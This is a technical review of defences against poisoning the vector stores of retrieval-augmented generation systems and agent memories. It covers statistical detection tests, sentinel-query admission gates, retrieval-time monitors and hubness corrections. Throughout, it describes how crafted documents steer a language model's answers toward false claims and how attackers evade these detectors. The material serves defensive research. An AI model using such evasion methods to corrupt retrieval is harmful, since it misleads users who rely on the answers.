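Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a similarity function k, called a kernel, in place of distance. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, show that its square equals

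E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2E k(X, Y).

*Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) proves that energy distance is an MMD with a kernel built from distances.

For two sets of m vectors and a kernel between 0 and 1, Gretton and colleagues give an MMD threshold of √(2/m) × (1 + √(2 ln(1/α))), where α is the accepted false-alarm probability. With 1,000 vectors in each set and α = 5%, this is 0.154. The formula holds for any distribution, so it is very cautious. A permutation test usually gives a lower threshold. It pools the two sets, divides the pool at random many times, recalculates the MMD each time, and uses the 95th percentile of those values as the threshold. *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* (2021) proves that this keeps the false-alarm probability at or below α at any sample size. The guarantee assumes independent entries, so a system that cuts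 documents into pieces should shuffle whole documents, not pieces.

Detection also depends on the kernel. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes an experiment in which MMD usually failed to distinguish adversarial images from natural ones, and argues that a better kernel can fix this.

Finally, a defender can train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure:

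1. Take equal numbers of reference and new vectors and label each with its set.
2. Shuffle them and divide them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train the classifier on the training part and measure its accuracy on the test part.
4. Compare that accuracy with guessing, for which the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with probability ½.

With 1,000 test vectors, the 5% threshold is an accuracy of about 52.6%.

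### Results on altered embeddings

The most direct evidence concerns Mahalanobis distance. In *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) crafted documents by adding arbitrary text to the end of a medical question. Across 225 combinations of collection, model, question set and added text, the crafted document reached the top two results for 58% to 100% of questions.

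To detect these documents, Xian and colleagues computed the mean and covariance of clean documents related to the questions they wanted to protect. A covariance matrix estimated from too few documents is unstable or impossible to invert, so they blended it with a matrix that has equal variance in every direction. They then flagged any document that scored above the 95th percentile of the clean ones. This caught nearly all the crafted documents in almost every case, and more than 95% of those from PoisonedRAG. Plain Euclidean distance would not have separated the PoisonedRAG documents so clearly. By design, the threshold also flags about 5% of legitimate documents, or about 50,000 in a collection of a million.

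An upper threshold on Mahalanobis distance would miss a vector at the centre of the reference data, because its distance is zero. Legitimate high-dimensional vectors almost never have a distance near zero, so a defender should set a lower threshold too.

*VectorSmuggle* tested detectors trained on a clean batch against vectors altered to carry hidden data, which is a different attack from adversarial insertion. The detectors caught vectors that noise, scaling or a constant offset had moved noticeably, with an AUC of at least 0.85. They did no better than guessing on small rotations, because a rotation preserves the similarities between vectors and barely changes the distribution of each coordinate. The paper concludes that statistical detection is useful as a first filter but should not be the main protection.

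### Why a few crafted entries disappear in a large sample

A kernel implicitly maps each vector to a point in a larger space, and the MMD is the distance between the average points of the two sets. Suppose that a share e of the new data is crafted and the rest has the same distribution as the reference data. The new average is then

(1 − e) × reference average + e × crafted average.

Subtracting the reference average leaves e × (crafted average − reference average). The squared MMD and the energy distance are therefore both e² times their values for the crafted entries alone.

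If 40 of 2 million entries are crafted, e is 0.00002 and the factor is 4 in 10 billion. If the same 40 are in a batch of 1,000, e is 0.04 and the factor is 0.0016.

A test can reliably detect the remaining difference only if it is large compared with the chance variation in the estimate. For example, suppose the kernel is the inner product of unit-length vectors, and the average similarity is 0.95 for pairs of crafted entries and 0.3 for all other pairs. The squared MMD for the crafted entries alone is then 0.95 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.65. If the similarity of legitimate pairs has a standard deviation of 0.1, Gretton and colleagues' variance formula gives the estimate a standard deviation of at most about 0.28/m for two sets of m vectors. The last column of the table divides the expected squared MMD by this standard deviation. A value well above 2 would usually cause an alarm.

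| Entries tested | Crafted entries | Dilution factor | Difference relative to chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection of 2 million | 40 | 4 in 10 billion | 0.002 |
| One batch of 1,000 | 40 | 0.0016 | 3.7 |
| One of four batches of 1,000 | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.2 |
| The four batches pooled | 40 | 0.0001 | 0.9 |
| 200 entries from one source or on one topic | 40 | 0.04 | 18 |

The ratio is proportional to the square of the number of crafted entries and inversely proportional to the sample size. Therefore, 40 crafted entries in a batch of 1,000 are about as easy to detect as 1,800 in 2 million.

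The classifier test can also miss a small number of crafted entries. If a classifier recognised every crafted entry but could not separate the rest from the reference data, its expected accuracy would be (1 + e)/2, where e is the crafted fraction of the new entries. For 40 crafted entries in 1,000, that is 52%, just below the 52.6% threshold for 1,000 test vectors. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula, the test would detect the attack about 35% of the time. The classifier would still be most confident that the crafted entries were new, so a reviewer could learn more from ranking entries by that confidence than from the test result. Real classifiers can do much worse, as Pathak and Sharma's did on coordinated insertions.

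Experiments on images show the same dilution. Rabanser and colleagues altered some or all of the images in various ways and tested samples of 1,000. MMD detected the change in 78% of trials when they altered all the images and in 44% when they altered 10%. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on a classifier's outputs detected it in 84% and 54% of trials, respectively. The researchers suggest that looking for individual outliers may work better in the 10% case, and they state that their methods are not a defence against worst-case adversarial attacks.

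### Testing batches, sources and topics

A defender should therefore run these tests on single batches, on everything from one source, or on the new entries about one topic. Running more tests produces more false alarms, and testing 100 topics a week at the 5% level gives about five. The Bonferroni correction lowers the level for each topic to 0.05%. A permutation test then needs at least 1,999 random divisions, because its smallest possible p-value is 1/(number of divisions + 1).

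An attacker can weaken the tests again by spreading insertions over time. In the table, dividing 40 entries among four batches reduces the ratio from 3.7 to 0.2 in each batch. Pooling the batches raises it only to 0.9, because pooling also adds legitimate entries. Grouping by source helps more if all the crafted entries come from one account, but an attacker may use several. Topic is harder to disguise, because a crafted document must lie near the queries it targets. If a topic receives only 200 new documents a year, 40 crafted documents stand out even if they arrive one at a time, but the defender may not notice until most of them are in the index.

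Grouping by topic does not help against attacks like the Black-Hole Attack, which spreads its vectors over all the clusters. The crafted share stays near 1% in each group, and the average of the crafted vectors is close to the average of the collection. With the inner product as the kernel, the MMD compares only these averages, so it could be almost zero even for the crafted vectors alone. A test for this attack should examine the cluster centres directly.

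### A check on distance to the centre

A defender could use the nearly empty regions that Li and colleagues found around the centroids of HotpotQA embeddings as follows:

1. Cluster one part of the reference data and compute the centroids.
2. For the remaining reference vectors, measure the distance to the nearest centroid and find the distance r below which only 0.1% of them fall.
3. Count the new vectors that lie closer than r to a centroid.

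The reference vectors in step 2 must be separate because each vector pulls its own cluster's centroid towards itself. There must also be many of them, since 0.1% of 10,000 is only ten.

A legitimate batch of 1,000 would contain one such vector on average, and only about one batch in 1,700 would contain six or more. If 1% of a batch were crafted vectors placed at the centroids, the count would be about 11. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the same distances would probably miss them, because ten vectors in 1,000 change the gap by at most 0.01, well below the threshold of 0.045. Counting works better because so few legitimate vectors lie near the centre.

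These figures are calculated. The count would probably miss most vectors built from public queries, as SeCon-RAG's centroid filter did. At that filter's detection rate of 13.5%, ten such vectors would add only one or two to the count, too few to trigger an alarm.

### Choosing and protecting the reference data

Reference data can come from documents collected before outsiders could contribute, documents that staff have reviewed, or a trusted publisher's text that the defender embeds. Xian and colleagues' method needs clean documents about every set of queries it protects, and collecting these takes much more work than collecting one general sample. The reference set should be several times larger than a batch, but making it larger still adds little. For a batch of 1,000, increasing the reference set from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold from 0.061 to 0.045, and adding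 more reference data cannot lower it below 0.043.

Crafted entries in the reference data hide similar ones in a batch. If they make up a fraction r of the reference data and a fraction e of the batch, the dilution factor becomes (e − r)². With 1% in the reference data, the factor for a batch with 4% falls from 0.0016 to 0.0009, and a batch with 1% shows no difference. Crafted entries can build up in the reference data if a system automatically adds each accepted batch, because a patient attacker can then raise r gradually. Keeping a fixed copy of the reference data and adding only reviewed entries prevents this.

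The defender must also stop anyone from changing the copy. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) notes that OWASP, a software-security organisation, recommends regular audits of a system's knowledge base but does not specify how to tie stored vectors to their text. *VectorSmuggle* proposes a cryptographic signature covering the vector, its source text and the model's name. Any later change to the vector would invalidate the signature, but an entry that was malicious when the system signed it would still pass the check.

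A test that examines only vectors can miss attacks even with perfect reference data. Gretton and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about how two distributions differ, no test can guarantee detecting the difference at a fixed sample size. Their example is a distribution made by resampling points from the original one. Similarly, someone who can write raw vectors could copy the vectors of random legitimate documents and attach different text. The copied vectors would pass the test, so the defender would have to check whether each vector matches its text.

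### Comparing documents with documents

Questions and documents usually have different embeddings, so a set of queries is a poor reference for new documents. A test that compared them would flag almost every legitimate batch.

The same separation between queries and documents could help a defender who uses documents as the reference. Crafted vectors built from public queries lie away from documents, so a classifier or a Mahalanobis distance test should be able to detect them. Li and colleagues did not test this. Either method would probably also flag legitimate pages that list common questions. Both would work poorly where queries and documents have similar embeddings, though the attack is weak there anyway.

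### Drift and changes of model

A successful test shows only that two sets differ, and collections change all the time as shops add product lines and companies enter new markets. If 10% of a batch concerns a legitimate new topic, its dilution factor is 0.01, about six times the factor for 40 crafted entries in 1,000. If the new topic is as far from the reference data as the crafted entries, it will cause the larger alarm.

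Comparing new data with reference data can raise alarms over harmless differences. Rabanser and colleagues' tests raised one on the original training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, which did not harm the classifier. A defender can reduce such alarms by setting the threshold to allow for the normal variation between earlier legitimate batches from the same source, but this also makes small attacks harder to detect.

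Reference vectors from an old embedding model can't be used to test vectors from a new one. Li and colleagues searched the same collection with queries embedded by two versions of BGE and found that only 48% to 64% of the top-ten results matched. With two versions of GTE, none of the results matched. The defender must therefore keep the reference text and embed it again with the new model. Li and colleagues estimate that embedding 138 million documents with OpenAI's larger model would cost about $1,079. At that rate, embedding 10,000 reference documents of similar length would cost about eight cents.

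Some systems avoid re-embedding the whole collection when the embedding model changes. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) learns a transformation from the new model's query embeddings to the old model's space, and keeps 95% to 99% of the retrieval performance of a full update. The stored documents and their reference vectors stay valid, but any reference set of queries needs replacing, because the transformed queries will not exactly match the old ones.

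Operators have to build most of this monitoring themselves. *VectorSmuggle* surveyed the documentation of seven vector stores, including Pinecone, Milvus and FAISS, and found no built-in check for unusual vectors at insertion. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) proposes tracking index versions, update times and the reputation of sources, with an immediate alert if a large share of retrieved text, such as 80%, suddenly comes from new or unverified sources.

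That example threshold would catch only the strongest attacks. With a full export, even the Black-Hole Attack usually stayed below it. An attack on a topic that accounts for one query in 1,000 could fill at most 0.1% of all places, so an operator would have to track the share for each topic.

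## Should entries be checked at insertion or at retrieval?

A check at insertion can stop a broad hub before any search returns it. But it has trouble distinguishing a few documents planted around one query from a legitimate upload on an obscure subject, because nobody has searched for either yet. A check at retrieval can use the current query and past queries, but by then the crafted entries are already in the index. Much of the evidence comes from Pathak and Sharma, who proposed a check at insertion in June 2026 and published an attack on it in August.

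### How long a crafted entry stays exposed

A periodic scan, such as a nightly count of retrievals, leaves a crafted entry in place until the next scan. If a hub is inserted at a random time, a daily scan finds it after twelve hours on average. In a system with 10,000 queries a day, a hub retrieved for 5% of them would appear in about 250 result lists before the scan finds it.

A check at insertion avoids this exposure only if the system hides new content until the check finishes. In *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the downside of hiding content by adding planted passages to 600 newsgroup posts and simulating a checking system running several seconds behind.

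| Policy | Retrievals of planted passages (median) |
|---|---|
| No check | 49 |
| Show new content at once, remove it if it fails the check | 34 |
| Show it at once, hide it after one second unless it has passed | 7 |
| Hide it until it has passed | 0 |

Hiding content until it passed its check delayed legitimate items by 6.3 seconds. The one-second policy showed them within 3 milliseconds but hid any that were still unchecked after one second. All six legitimate items in each run missed that deadline and disappeared, and five of them came back after a median gap of 5.3 seconds. When the checks kept up with the uploads, the deadline made no difference.

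These figures assume that the check makes no mistakes. Xu and colleagues also tested a real detector, which caught 125 of 128 passages written in the way it was designed to detect, but only 4 of 64 written in another way. It also refused 65 of 320 legitimate items. Changing the deadline for the check does not help against crafted entries that pass it, because they stay visible either way.

### A gate built from sentinel queries

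The admission gate that Pathak and Sharma proposed applies k-occurrence counting to one document at a time, before the document enters the index. It uses a fixed set of M sentinel queries, which are probe queries kept for this purpose:

1. For each sentinel qⱼ, store τⱼ, the similarity between qⱼ and its tenth-nearest document in the index.
2. When a document d arrives, compute its similarity to every sentinel. If the similarity to qⱼ exceeds τⱼ, then d would enter the top ten for qⱼ.
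3. Calculate h(d), the number of sentinels for which this happens divided by M.
4. Admit d if h(d) is at most a threshold θ. Otherwise, hold it for review.

The main experiment used 100,000 financial and medical documents and 5,571 sentinels. The sentinels consisted of half the available queries on each topic and the centroids of 500 topics. Pathak and Sharma set the limit θ at 0.0007, or about four sentinels, which flags 1% of ordinary documents.

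The gate caught every broad hub, but hubs aimed at a single topic were harder to catch when they attracted fewer queries.

| Share of the topic's queries captured | Share of all sentinels captured | Hubs caught |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 21.1% | 100% |
| 59% | 6.6% | 100% |
| 25% | 1.1% | 92.5% |
| 7% | Below 0.05% | 35.5% |

The attacker in these tests could choose any vector. When the attacker had to produce actual text, the gate caught 91% of topic hubs on average over five runs, with a low of 79%. The gate caught only 58% of topic hubs with E5-large, compared with all of them with the other four embedding models.

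Pathak and Sharma built the hubs from non-sentinel queries on the same topics as the sentinels, so the sentinels covered every topic under attack. The test does not show what happens when an attack targets a topic the defender's sentinels don't cover.

A single threshold for all topics was enough, apparently because a vector close to one topic's queries tends to attract queries on other topics too. The hub that captured 59% of its topic also captured about 370 sentinels overall, far more than one topic contains. The low threshold of four probably helps too. Topics that have any sentinels have about 15 on average, so a hub that captures a third of a topic's sentinels exceeds the threshold.

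The gate adds little time to each insertion. Embedding a document took 26.4 ms, inserting it into an HNSW index took 2.0 ms, and scoring it against the sentinels and updating the stored similarities took 0.9 ms, about 3.1% of the total. Scoring time stayed roughly constant as the index grew to a million vectors, because it depends on the number of sentinels. The slowdown was greater under heavy load, and with eight threads inserting documents at once, the gate reduced throughput by 29%. Calculating the thresholds with HNSW instead of exact search changed 1.2% of decisions, mostly for natural hubs and never for an attack.

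### Keeping the sentinels up to date

Sentinels become outdated when users start asking about new subjects. Pathak (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Redundancy*, points out that one new sentinel is enough to reveal such a shift but not enough to reject a hub in the new subject. The gate rejects a document only when a set number of sentinels retrieve it, so rejecting a hub takes several sentinel queries from the same region.

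Suppose that the gate turns each new query into a sentinel after an initial period of observation. Let K be the number of queries in the whole stream that would return the hub, H the number of those that arrive during the observation period, and d the number of additional sentinels needed to reject the hub. If every later query that returns the hub supplies one new sentinel, users receive the hub

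min(K, H + d)

times. With a limit of 14, an observation period of five queries and a hub that every query retrieves, users receive it 19 times. If only ten queries would ever return it, all ten do so and the gate never gathers enough evidence.

In a simulation with 112 hubs, a gate that kept adding sentinels allowed a median of 19 retrievals. A gate that stopped once it had covered the new subject allowed a median of 248.5, which would probably have been higher in a longer simulation. Placing sentinels in the right region beforehand reduced the median to zero, but to do this a defender would have to know what users were about to ask.

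Approximate search can also keep the gate from gathering enough evidence, because a new query counts as evidence against a hub only if the search returns that hub. On 8.8 million passages, the gate always gathered enough evidence using HNSW with an ef_search of 16 (recall 0.64), but did so in a quarter of runs with an ef_search of 8 (recall 0.47). Yet it always succeeded using an IVF index with compressed vectors at a recall of about 0.3, and never using one with uncompressed vectors at 0.46. Recall averages over all results, whereas the gate depends on the search returning one particular document. Using exact search only for the sentinels solved the problem for three embedding models at the calibrated thresholds.

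The gate can also remove useful documents, which is a larger problem. Pathak simulated a changing collection with three samples of 3,000 articles on COVID-19 and 50 recurring queries. The gate had at most 40 sentinels and excluded, without human review, any document that six of them retrieved. The table shows the change in nDCG@10, a measure of ranking quality that rewards relevant documents near the top.

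| Policy | With a planted hub | Without a planted hub |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse documents at insertion | −27.4% | −28.5% |
| Remove documents later | −45.4% | −46.2% |
| Do both | −45.3% | −46.2% |

The number of excluded documents is a poor guide to this loss. With later removal and a planted hub, 96.8% of documents were still in the index at the end, but users missed 64.3% of the relevant results they would otherwise have received because the gate was excluding those documents at the time. All the queries concerned one disease, so a good general article could answer many of them and look like a hub. The loss might be smaller in a more varied collection, or with a threshold chosen for this collection. Even so, the experiment is a strong argument for reviewing flagged documents instead of refusing them automatically.

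An insertion check also misses hubs that entered before it had suitable sentinels. When Pathak loaded the whole collection first, the check had no effect and users received the planted hub about 2,160 times. Removing entries later cut this to 166 but lowered nDCG@10 by 33.1%. A system that checks insertions therefore still needs to scan its existing entries.

### Ten documents around one query

The gate flags documents that many queries retrieve, so it can miss a document aimed at only one query. Pathak and Sharma's August paper uses a small group of such documents. Each is close to the target query but to few sentinels, so it passes the gate. Together they surround the query and displace the legitimate results. Ten of them take virtually every place in the top ten, with both exact search and HNSW. Smaller groups take proportionately fewer places, so four documents take four.

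The attack also works with fluent text that states a false claim. When Pathak and Sharma tested such documents in a complete RAG system with the language model Qwen2.5-7B, the claim appeared in the answers to 88% of the target queries, compared with 0% without them. A filter for unnatural text caught none of these documents, because their wording was slightly more predictable to a language model than that of ordinary documents.

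Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, independently confirm that a few documents can capture a known query. They inserted five documents that repeated each target query into collections of 5,183 and 3,633 documents. With a small BGE model, at least one inserted document reached the top ten for every query. The collections were much smaller than Pathak and Sharma's, and the inserted documents were not designed to pass a gate.

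Pathak and Sharma also added two tests to the gate that examine new documents as a group. One measures how similar recently added documents are to one another, and the other checks whether several of them would appear for the same sentinel. These tests catch many groups, but in the main collection an attacker could still take an average of 4.5 of the ten places without detection. Allowing a false-positive rate of up to 10% on legitimate uploads did not lower this average. The average fell to zero only when the tests flagged every legitimate upload on a single topic.

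The attack worked better in other settings. On a collection of general web text, undetected documents took 7.8 places, and across five embedding models they took between 7.6 and 9.3. With E5-large, the gate admitted only 9% of single documents aimed directly at a query, the lowest rate of the five, yet undetected groups took the most places. How often a gate rejects single documents is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles groups.

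More sentinels help somewhat. When Pathak and Sharma cut the number of sentinels from 5,570 to 1,114, the share of places lost to undetected documents rose from 44% to 88%. The group tests also need a record of all recent insertions. If a collection is spread over several servers and each checks only its own entries, an attacker can send one document from a group to each server, and none of them can detect the group.

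### The limit of insertion tests

Pathak and Sharma argue that a better insertion test would not solve the problem. Let A be the distribution of attack batches and B the distribution of legitimate batches of the same size on a single topic. The total variation distance TV(A, B) is the largest difference between the probabilities that A and B assign to the same set of possible batches. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

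Their proposition concerns any test that uses only the embeddings in a batch and the sentinels. If the test's recall is the share of attack batches it flags, then

recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV(A, B).

A test flags some set of batches. Its recall is the probability of that set under A, and its false-positive rate is the probability under B. By the definition of total variation distance, these differ by at most TV(A, B). Adding randomness to the test does not help, because it only averages over several such sets. If TV(A, B) were 0.03, a test with a false-positive rate of 1% could catch at most 4% of attacks.

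The inequality applies to any detection problem, so its practical importance depends on how small the distance is. Pathak and Sharma did not prove the distance is small. Instead, they trained a classifier on thousands of attack and legitimate batches, using the similarities within each batch, its overall shape and its position relative to the sentinels. The table gives the classifier's AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

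| Legitimate batches compared with the attacks | AUC |
|---|---|
| Real topics in their natural positions, including niche topics | 1.00 |
| Real topics moved to regions that sentinels cover poorly | 0.46 |

The 4.2% detection rate mentioned earlier comes from a test in which the legitimate uploads included the moved batches. The classifier flagged 3.8% of those batches, nearly the same rate as attacks.

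This is weaker evidence than the word "limit" suggests, because a classifier can fail to separate two distributions that differ. The choice of legitimate batches matters even more. The classifier separated attacks perfectly from niche topics in their natural positions and failed only on batches that the researchers had placed elsewhere. If legitimate uploads seldom fall in such regions, an operator could hold every upload there for review and catch most attacks with few false alarms.

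How often real uploads fall far from every sentinel is unknown. A company's first documents on a new product could do so if no sentinel covers the subject yet. Operators can count how many past uploads to their own collection fall in this region. The proposition also doesn't cover tests that examine the text, its source or later queries.

*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) checks new entries against recent real queries before inserting them into an AI agent's long-term memory. It rejects an entry that is unusually close to those queries compared with trusted entries. An attacker who moves an entry's embedding away from the target query to avoid detection also lowers the entry's rank in the results. Combinations of defences caught every attack in the main tests with no false positives.

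The guarantee behind this method depends on conditions that an attack on a single query may not meet. The target query must resemble recent queries, and a rarely asked question may not. The crafted entry must also be closer to the target than the best trusted entry by a sufficient margin, so an entry that only just outranks legitimate ones may escape detection. Gowda found that replacing words with synonyms avoided detection with almost no loss of retrieval. A user working with the attacker can also invalidate the guarantee by submitting queries that distort the recent query history.

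### Checks at retrieval that ignore demand

Moving a check to retrieval helps only if the check uses the right information. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested simple detectors on the similarity scores of the five passages retrieved for each question. One detector flagged large gaps between scores, and another flagged a wide spread. Dahal and Xiong set the thresholds to flag 1% of clean queries, then counted how many successful PoisonedRAG attacks each detector stopped.

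| Detector | HotpotQA, 1 crafted passage | HotpotQA, 5 | NQ, 1 | NQ, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 59 of 60 | 0 of 96 | 32 of 64 | 1 of 92 |
| Score spread | 59 of 60 | 0 of 96 | 36 of 64 | 1 of 92 |

A single crafted passage can stand out because it scores much higher than the legitimate ones, but when five crafted passages fill the list, no legitimate scores remain for comparison. Detection also failed with another answering model and with cosine similarity instead of the inner product. Pathak and Sharma's attack fills the list in the same way, so these detectors would probably miss it too.

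Comparing words has a different weakness, which is that it can also remove good answers. Sung and colleagues removed retrieved documents that contained nearly all the important words of a query. With a retriever that combined keyword search and a simple form of embedding, this eliminated crafted documents that repeated the whole query. On scientific claims, it lowered nDCG@10 for clean searches only from 0.465 to 0.440. On nutrition questions, which are mostly very short, it halved the score from 0.267 to 0.134, because good answers often contain all the words of a short question. When the crafted documents contained only four of a query's words, a filter strict enough to remove most of them lowered the scores for clean searches to below 0.1 on both collections.

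Checking retrieved documents for similarity may also become less effective. Jung, Zheng and colleagues (*CamoDocs*, 2026) mixed crafted passages with harmless text and chose words that spread the documents' embeddings apart. They report that clustering defences such as TrustRAG still reduced the attack's success, but performance fell sharply on questions that depended on the retrieved text.

### Using demand to find planted groups

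Pathak and Sharma's retrieval-time detector, introduced earlier, looks for new documents that fill one query's results but appear for few other queries. It combines two inputs:

- **Recency:** the share of a query's results that entered the index within a recent period.
- **Concentration of demand:** how few different queries retrieve the same group of new documents.

The detector needs the time at which each document entered the index and a log of recent queries and results.

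The detector caught all 300 attacks in its test and raised no alarm on 714 queries that retrieved legitimate uploads. The 300 attempts were independent, so the true detection rate for attacks of this kind is probably above 99%. It is harder to know whether real demand resembles the demand in the test.

Pathak and Sharma used queries from public test collections to stand in for users, rather than a log from a working service, and each legitimate upload covered a topic shared by many of those queries. Real searches include far more repetition and rewording, so planted groups probably look more isolated in these tests than they would in practice. If a hundred users ask the same question in different words, a group planted around that question will appear for many distinct queries and look like a document in demand.

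Rarely asked questions cause the opposite problem. Suppose a company uploads ten documents about an obscure component and one engineer searches for it. As in an attack, the documents are new, they fill the results, and no other query has retrieved them. If the detector flags them, it raises a false alarm. An operator could reduce false alarms by requiring a minimum number of searches before the detector judges a group, but reaching that number may take months, and until then a planted group can mislead the few people who ask.

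Pathak and Sharma acknowledge that an attacker could send fake queries to create demand, but they did not test how many it would take. Faking demand should be easy on a public search site and harder in a company's internal system, where an outsider may be able to plant a document by e-mail but cannot run searches. Counting user accounts instead of queries would make the attack harder, though not for an attacker who controls many accounts.

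The detector is a monitor that periodically reviews recent retrievals, so it may not stop the first user from receiving a planted claim. As with a scan, the window of exposure is the time between reviews, but each review covers only recent results instead of the whole collection. Pathak and Sharma recommend using the monitor with the insertion gate, since the gate handles broad hubs and the monitor handles groups aimed at one query.

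No independent group appears to have tested either the gate or the demand detector. Pathak and Sharma wrote both papers, and Pathak alone wrote the study of upkeep, so all three could share the same assumptions about queries and legitimate uploads. The closest independent support comes from Deshmukh and Das's *MemShield*, which uses a different signal. At retrieval, it checks whether entries in an AI agent's memory share writers, arrived in a burst or came from similar contexts. This check found at least 93% of planted entries in tests with two language models. When those models judged entries one at a time, one found 31% of planted entries and the other found none. The complete system also asks a language model about borderline cases. Across 12 attacks and four language models, it raised the median share of planted entries found from 30% to 100%. These results support looking for coordination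 among entries, but they do not test whether demand can reveal it.

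## What limits the damage when detection fails?

A defence can limit an attack without identifying the crafted entries. It can change how the system scores vectors so that central ones lose their advantage, or combine passages so that one false claim cannot decide the answer. No such defence works against every attack described so far, and several make ordinary searches worse.

### Reducing hubness

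The simplest transform subtracts the average stored vector from every vector and rescales the results to length 1. A central vector gets its advantage from the direction that the embeddings share, and the subtraction removes that direction. Suppose two documents have the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), and an attacker inserts (1, 0). A query at (0.96, 0.28) has a cosine of 0.96 with the crafted vector and 0.94 with the first document, so the crafted vector ranks first. Subtracting the documents' average, (0.8, 0), changes these cosines to 0.50 and 0.87, so the document ranks first.

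Z-score normalisation, as usually defined for this purpose, subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate and divides the result by their standard deviation. Under cosine similarity the division has no effect, and the subtraction removes only the direction in which all coordinates are equal, which is usually not the direction that text embeddings share. A third method, noHub, computes new positions for the vectors on a sphere to spread them evenly while keeping similar ones together.

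Li and colleagues tested all three against the Black-Hole Attack, using Contriever and exact search. Each cell gives malicious occupancy (MO@10), followed by recall where they reported it.

| Collection | No transform | Centring and rescaling | Z-score normalisation | noHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0% | 1.7% / 58.7% | 83.1% / 85.8% | 0.7% / 5.5% |
| MSMARCO | 54.9% | 12.3% / 76.7% | 65.4% / 89.7% | 13.9% / 11.4% |
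| NQ | 52.9% | 10.0% / 66.8% | 68.7% / 87.5% | 47.3% / 10.4% |

Z-score normalisation left occupancy higher than no transform at all, and noHub made the search nearly useless. Centring is the only one of the three worth considering, but its recall is low. A search whose results are 83% crafted entries cannot also return 86% of the legitimate ones, so the recall figures must come from collections without crafted vectors. They seem to measure agreement with exact search on the original embeddings. If so, a recall of 59% means that many results changed, but it does not measure how many of the new results were worse.

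Li and colleagues don't report testing against an attacker who recalculates the cluster centres after the transform. Such an attacker might recover part of the effect, because subtracting one overall average still leaves each cluster with its own centre. Hara, Suzuki and colleagues found that natural hubs remained after centring for this reason.

Zhang and colleagues tested a method that corrects scores using a bank of typical queries. For each stored entry, the system keeps its similarities p to the K bank queries closest to it. If the top result for a user's query also appears in the results for the bank, the system replaces each entry's similarity s with

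exp(βs) / Σ exp(βp),

where β sets the strength of the correction and the sum runs over the K bank queries. An entry that is as close to all K bank queries as it is to the user's query scores 1/K, however close that is. An entry that matches the user's query much better than it matches the bank scores higher.

The method, called querybank normalisation, stopped hubs aimed at all captions but not hubs aimed at one concept.

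| Captions the altered image targeted | Ranked first without the correction | Ranked first with it |
|---|---|---|
| All captions | 85.1% | 0.0% |
| Captions containing a chosen word | 28.6% | 22.9% |
| Captions in one cluster | 100% | 95.3% |

Zhang and colleagues explain that the target captions differ from the typical queries in the bank, so a hub built for them receives little correction. The method slightly improved searches of a clean collection, where the share of captions whose own photograph ranked first rose from 48.4% to 49.9%. Its main drawback is upkeep, since a large service might need millions of bank queries and must update the stored similarities whenever the collection changes. If it updates them only periodically, a new hub goes uncorrected until the next update. With a variant that runs over 100 times faster, the hubs aimed at all captions reached the top ten for 45.2%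 of captions, compared with 12.2% for the full method.

### Reranking and query rewriting

A reranker is a second model that rescores the retrieved candidates, usually from the query and each candidate's text. It could demote a vector whose text is unrelated to the query, but it can only choose among the candidates it receives. When Li and colleagues added reranking to a question-answering pipeline, the Black-Hole Attack's success rate stayed above 80% on all three question sets, even with the longest candidate list they tried. An attacker who writes raw vectors can also attach text that a reranker will score highly.

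Reranking is even less likely to remove crafted documents that really do discuss the subject. Chen and colleagues retrieved 50 candidates, reranked them and kept five. With 40 crafted documents, reranking lowered the Hub-Satellite attack's retrieval success by 0.4 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the size of the collection. The share of answers that promoted the attacker's product or practice fell by 2.8 to 4.8 points, to between 27% and 38%.

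Rewriting the user's query before the search is meant to defeat documents written for one exact wording. It had little effect on satellites because they cover many wordings. Retrieval success fell by an average of 1.1 points across three collection sizes, and rose slightly in two of them. The average share of answers that promoted the attacker's choice stayed at 34.5%. Chen and colleagues did not test query rewriting against a group planted around a single query, where it might still help.

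### Checking that a vector matches its text

A system that stores the text of each entry can embed that text itself and compare the result with the stored vector. In the Black-Hole Attack, the attacker chooses a position near a cluster centre and attaches text afterwards, so the two vectors should differ. The check cannot detect an altered image or a document written to be retrieved, such as a Satellite or a GASLITE passage, because the model produces the stored vector from that input.

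An honest supplier's vector rarely matches a recomputed one exactly, because rounding varies with the processor and batch size, so a check that compares the two must allow some tolerance. *Signed but Steerable* measures what an attacker can do within that tolerance. Suppose the right document is 40 degrees from a query and its closest competitor is 45 degrees away, a margin of 5 degrees. If the check accepts vectors up to 6 degrees from the recomputed ones, the attacker can turn the competitor's vector towards the query and make it rank first. In general, if the check accepts a cosine of at least τ, queries with a margin below arccos τ are exposed. An operator can therefore calculate the exposure from honest vectors and a query log, without running an attack.

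The table gives results for the BGE-M3 model on 3,648 questions about Wikipedia passages. In the last column, the attacker knows other questions about the passage but not the user's wording.

| Lowest accepted cosine | Angle | Exposed, query known | Exposed, wording unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 24.6% | 4.5% |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 74.9% | 21.7% |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 99.6% | 62.2% |
| 0.904 | 25.3° | 100% | 81.2% |

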